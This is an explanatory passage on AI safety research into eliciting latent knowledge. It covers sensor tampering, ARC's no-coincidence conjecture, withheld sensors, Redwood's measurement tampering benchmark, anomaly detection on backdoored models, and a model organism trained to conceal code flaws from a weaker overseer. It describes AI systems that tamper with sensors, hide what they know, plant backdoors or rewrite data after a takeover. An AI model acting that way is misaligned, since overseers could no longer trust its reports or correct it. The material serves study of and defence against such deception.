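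In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also tries to state precisely why it expects explanations to exist. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. It considers reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. The coincidence occurs when a circuit has no input ending in n zeros that produces an output ending in n zeros.

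For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random rearrangement of the strings would therefore have about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of having none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has none, some short advice about the circuit will make an efficient checker accept it, and that for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice will. The checker may make some mistakes, so the advice need not be a proof.

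*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a step towards applying the conjecture to AI. They identify conditions under which very wide neural networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, which makes them a suitable baseline for spotting coincidences. They argue that if the conjecture is false, computations that nobody can explain may be common, including inside AI models.

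Even if the conjecture is true, it would not solve the problem of sensor tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the ELK plan into three steps: define what an explanation is, find explanations for important behaviour, and check whether a particular case is due to a given explanation. The conjecture concerns whether explanations exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them or to tell whether a given explanation is the reason the diamond appears in a particular video.

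The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made little progress on that last step. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on predicting how a model will behave from its internal workings, including how often it would do something catastrophic that never appears in tests. Because a finished model might be obfuscated, ARC hopes to monitor training and record each new structure as the model acquires it. An overseer built this way might know everything the model had learned, but that knowledge would not let it tell tampering from success if the model had never learned the difference.

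Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he thinks all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but that the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable is less than 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. His earlier 20 per cent estimate was about a separate question, a theorem on telling mechanisms apart. He still believes that explanations could help train models according to what causes the sensors to look good, but ARC has not worked on this much recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

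## Extra sensors, better predictors and what experiments show

Tampering that an AI has missed can still leave traces that other equipment might detect or a better predictor might learn to recognise.

### Redundant and hardened sensors

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, such as cameras that watch one another, and they count a person who visits the vault and writes a report as a sensor too. But they would not rely on this approach, because a sophisticated enough system with a complex enough plan might defeat every sensor. In the worst case, it would incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. They also think it dangerous for an owner to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, which would still be searching for plans that fool people and withholding what it knew about those plans.

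If a thief has fooled the AI as well as the owner, the AI has no knowledge of the theft to hold back. Extra sensors then serve the same purpose as in any other building, though a skilled enough thief might still defeat them all.

Much depends on whether the thief can control each sensor separately. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) analyses this for sensors that estimate the carbon content of soil, θ, at a site whose owner earns carbon credits. The owner may interfere, for instance by drying the soil. Interference of strength s changes sensor i's average reading from θ to θ + αᵢs, where αᵢ is known.

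Suppose, with invented numbers and no random error, that the multiples for two sensors are 1 and 3, and the sensors read 22 and 26 grams per kilogram. The difference of 4 must equal 2s, so s is 2 and the true value is 20. If both multiples were the same, the sensors would agree however much the owner interfered. If the owner could alter each report separately, each would have its own unknown shift, leaving N + 1 unknowns that N reports cannot determine. The paper's guarantee does not cover that case. Redundant sensors therefore help most when one act of tampering affects them in different, predictable ways, or when the thief cannot reach all of them.

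### Three fallback routes

In the Alignment Research Center's post on indistinguishable mechanisms, Christiano considers what to do if no efficient test can distinguish tampering from success. One option is to make tampering harder than the task, so that the easiest way to get a good picture is to protect the diamond. Engineers would install redundant sensors, study how they fail and have teams try to defeat them. Christiano points out that a human rebellion today could hardly succeed without leaving a trace. Other AI systems could help design the sensors, and people could watch for plans that build a separate agent to do the tampering. The sensors would only have to help settle whether a given record could be the result of tampering, not prove that tampering took place, and people could reject anything avoidable that looked odd.

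Christiano has two objections to this route. If a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, a successful takeover could rewrite the dataset afterwards, however good the cameras were. He also finds it frightening to depend on a balance of physical power in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could, since a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset it. Comparing tampering with the task is irrelevant for an outside thief, who has no interest in protecting the diamond, so tampering has to be beyond the thief's means altogether.

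A less demanding route is to make the sensors robust enough that nobody could defeat them without trying. A planner that generated actions at random would then almost never tamper by accident. The remaining step is to show that the proposer of the plans can distinguish deliberate tampering from honest attempts at the task, even if the predictor cannot. Christiano sees this step as the main obstacle, because a proposer might also find plans that work without distinguishing why they work. He is not certain of this, since the prime number example does not easily carry over to proposers.

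The risk of tampering also never falls to zero, because a planner could always find, by chance, the simple action of building an agent that tampers. Christiano replies that this agent would have to tamper deliberately, which might again make the tampering detectable. But the earlier example of repeated memory access shows how a planner can come to favour tampering without anything in the system representing it as tampering. Engineers would have to block such shortcuts before the system learned them. An outside thief is certainly tampering deliberately, but nobody can inspect the thief's reasoning.

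The last route is to check that the AI "knows what's going on". Researchers would define knowledge so that a dangerous AI counts as knowing what it is doing, and build a detector that catches any tampering an AI knows about. They would also need to verify that the particular AI they are using understands its situation well enough for the detector to work. To check this, they might look for a detailed model inside the AI of how the objects in the room behave, or track how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about the room and treat any increase as a warning.

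Christiano calls this route a vague catch-all, but it is the only one of the three that treats the AI's ignorance as something to measure. Its weakness is that a predictor with good general understanding may still not know the answer to a particular question. For example, it could understand rooms, cameras and diamonds very well and still overlook one way into the vault.

### Withheld sensors and imaginary ones

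Suppose the owner hides a scale under the pedestal and keeps its readings out of the system. If the robber from the earlier example takes the diamond and leaves the camera replaying old footage, the scale registers the missing weight, whatever the predictor computes.

Asking the predictor what a scale *would* show is different. It wrongly predicts that the robbery will fail, so it forecasts the full weight of the diamond. Its forecasts for an imaginary microphone or X-ray machine would be equally reassuring, because they would follow from the same error. Imaginary sensors can therefore expose tampering that is hidden from people, but only if the predictor represents it.

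The real scale, however, gives a reading only after the vault has carried out the plan. By then the diamond may be gone, although the owner can still investigate and retrain the predictor before relying on it again.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how both kinds of sensor could fail. One proposal is to show withheld readings to the people who label the reporter's training examples, so they notice more tampering. But the AI may deduce that the extra sensors exist, perhaps from the owner's past behaviour. The reporter could then learn to simulate a person who has seen all the readings. This may not take much more computation than simulating a person who has seen only the video.

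Another proposal is to install sensors at random and train a model, Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. In training, every description matches a real sensor. When someone later describes a sensor that does not exist, a well-informed model may treat this as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset and forecast accordingly. Even a model that handles imaginary sensors properly may give an unhelpful answer, because if the tamperer would have found and rigged the sensor, the rigged reading is the correct forecast. In the most extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with replicas. If someone tests a replica egg by breaking it, the machines make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

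People could also run experiments after the plan is carried out, perhaps with another AI's help. These fail if the tampering has disabled the equipment they need, and an experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and create false evidence of a problem. One remedy would be to trust only experiments that expose tampering in fewer steps than it takes to fake such evidence. But suppose that after 10N + 100 steps of tampering, it takes N steps to undo the work and reveal it. Exposing a 200-step effort then takes 10 steps, while exposing a 3,100-step effort takes 300. Since a simple act of tampering from scratch takes fewer than 300 steps, the rule would reject the evidence of the longer effort, and the most thoroughly compromised vault could look the safest.

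The remaining hope is that hidden tampering resembles tampering that people can recognise, so that a small change to the plan would make the screen show something absurd. This fails if small changes stop the plan from working. For example, an AI could begin by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any altered version of the plan would then produce no tampering.

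### A flaw the thief does not know about

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum essay, treats the vault's planner and an outside thief separately. People rate the planner's plans only on the ordinary sensors, so it gains nothing by faking the withheld ones. The essay therefore suggests comparing the predictor's forecasts for the two sets of sensors and treating a mismatch as a sign of tampering. Because this check compares forecasts, it catches only tampering that the predictor foresees. Comparing the real readings would remove that restriction but would mean waiting until the vault had acted.

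Commenters raised two further problems. First, a screen placed well in front of two cameras fools both, even if the planner targeted only one, and a counterfeit diamond fools a whole grid of cameras. Withheld sensors are therefore most useful when they measure something different, such as weight. Second, the check becomes less informative with use, because engineers who keep redesigning the system until the mismatch disappears may end up with one that fools both sets of sensors. One commenter thought the evidence would weaken gradually, so the check could still be worth repeating a few times.

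A thief, unlike the planner, may want to fool every sensor. The essay suggests looking for something the thief doesn't know about, such as a tiny imperfection in the diamond. An invented diamond shown on a screen would lack it, and comparison with earlier footage would reveal the difference. Checking the real footage this way could catch a thief whom the predictor had missed.

The method fails if the thief put up the screen before the first recording, because there is then no genuine footage to compare. It also fails if the thief knows the diamond perfectly, perhaps by using the real one to generate the fake images. A replay of old footage would also show the imperfection. One commenter suggested adding a timestamp or watermark to the camera, which the thief could not learn from the diamond alone. According to the essay, there is a barrier in principle if the thief can run the vault's own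 system and plan around its answers.

### A predictor that knows more

A more capable predictor should miss fewer tricks, but only if its training rewards detecting them. Extra sensors can also help. The mistaken predictor in the earlier memory example forecasts the video correctly, so more video does not correct it. If it also had to forecast the scale's reading, it would predict the diamond's full weight in nearly all the cases where the diamond was gone, and training would penalise the error heavily. The drawback is that the scale would no longer be a withheld sensor.

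If every reading the predictor must forecast is the same whether or not the thief succeeds, the predictor may never calculate which happened. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that the plan may still contain the answer. Researchers could try to extract the predictor's model of the world and use it to work out whether the thief succeeded. This goes beyond eliciting latent knowledge, since it produces a conclusion the AI had not reached.

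A predictor might also reason about thieves without knowing their methods, just as a casual chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. It could recognise that a highly skilled thief will probably get the diamond and that the camera image will look normal afterwards. It would then give less weight to a normal image when the thief was more skilled. It might also prefer plans that leave fewer openings, such as sealing the vault rather than connecting it to an outside network.

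Christiano and colleagues propose detecting manipulation by comparing possible outcomes, which requires the AI to work out what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently. They hope that the general reasoning the AI uses to predict the adversary's success will also let it do this, but they think it fairly plausible that the problem will remain open even after someone solves narrow ELK. Working out what would have happened is relatively easy when the AI compares its own possible actions, but much harder when another agent chooses.

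### The measurement tampering benchmark

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the first experiments on using agreement between several measurements to detect tampering. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector does not see in training.

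| Dataset | What is true? | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault after some computer code runs? | Printed shine, hardness and contents of the vault |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | An auditor's checks of the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition in a list? | Three features that a revised text should have if it does |
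| Function correctness | Does a short program do what it should? | Results of test cases |

Every dataset has a trusted part, simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and an untrusted part, where all the measurements may look good even when the true answer is no. In the diamond set, the code might remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and change the functions that print the other two measurements. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so no AI was trying to evade detection.

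The researchers first trained language models to forecast the measurements, then tried to turn them into tampering detectors. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The most successful method overall looked for cases where measurements disagreed, such as two cameras showing different scenes. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate these cases from trusted ones. The probe was meant to also recognise tampering that had fooled every measurement. It scored 0.93 on the diamond set with a 350-million-parameter model. With a cutoff meant to let 5 per cent of fakes through, it let through 3.8 per cent.

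The method also beat the simple baselines on the stories and the text properties, but it did much worse than detectors trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond set. In its results section, every method performs well below the detector trained on true answers, but according to its summary, four methods come close.

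In one version of the stories, the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the method failed. Roger and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned to predict what the auditor would find instead of whether tampering had occurred. They also warn that the approach can't handle tampering by outsiders. A thief whom the vault stops and a thief who succeeds might both have left evidence of tampering, so the possibility of such evidence doesn't show whether the theft succeeded.

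### What a missed case can mean

A detector may miss a fake because it fails to find the model's representation of the tampering, or because the model never represented the tampering at all. To help interpret the detectors' scores, Roger and colleagues trained two more detectors on the true answers. One was made by retraining the whole network, which gives only a loose ceiling on the other detectors' scores because the network may learn new information during retraining. The other was a linear probe, which can use only information that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers reveals.

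If the linear probe succeeds where an ordinary detector fails, the information was present in the model and the detector missed it. The probe may still have used a feature that correlates with tampering but plays no part in the forecast, which would not meet ARC's criteria for knowledge. If only the retrained network succeeds, the original model may have stored the information in a more complicated form, or the network may have learned to spot tampering from the labels. If both fail, a natural explanation is that the original model lacked the information, but too little training could produce the same result. These scores are averages, so they don't show why a detector missed any particular fake.

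Function correctness comes closest to unnoticed tampering. One program in the paper should add two numbers but returns twice the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A model can predict both results by doubling 1 and doubling 2, without considering 1 + 2. It would then not know about the fault and so could not report it. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the test results may not require working out whether the program is correct.

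Otherwise they tried to avoid such cases by looking for tasks in which models could forecast the measurements well and could learn the true answer when given it. They hoped that forecasting would require computing the truth, but they had no simple test to confirm this.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) gives a clearer example of failed reporting. Researchers altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were writing them. All 19 assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change, but almost none said that anyone had interfered. Those that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The lower probabilities show that the models registered something odd, but not that they recognized it as tampering.

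### Experiments on models that already know

Later work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual internal causes, has mostly tested unusual behavior that researchers planted in the models. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. A simple detector told the two apart with an average score of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on similar models and found none that worked across all models and tasks. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scored at least 0.98 on several kinds of planted backdoor in language models. In all these experiments, training had taught the model to treat the unusual inputs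 differently, so there was an internal difference to find.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) make this requirement explicit in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a problem they want to study. Theirs looks for security flaws in code and conceals the ones that a weaker overseer would probably miss. They argue that if such a model cannot find the flaws, researchers learn little about an extraction method when it fails to extract them.

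They therefore chose hard examples that the original model had solved in at least four of six attempts and the weaker model in at most one of six. They then trained the original model to hide its answers while still working them out in its private reasoning. In response to an ordinary prompt, the trained model reported none of the hard flaws, but it identified them in its reasoning about as often as the original model. Finke and colleagues also describe other studies that implant a secret through training or use censored models that already have the relevant knowledge.

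These designs suit the study of dishonesty because they ensure that there is knowledge to elicit. For the same reason, they cannot measure how often an AI would fail to notice tampering.

Even with these precautions, it is hard to rule out that a model failed to report a flaw because it did not know about it. The original model found only 71 per cent of the hard flaws in the test examples, although nobody had trained it to hide any. One extraction method trains the concealing model on the weaker model's answers to unrelated questions, in the hope of disrupting its habit of concealment. The same training cut the original model's score from 71 to 32 per cent, so a low score afterwards may mean that the method has damaged the ability it was meant to reveal.
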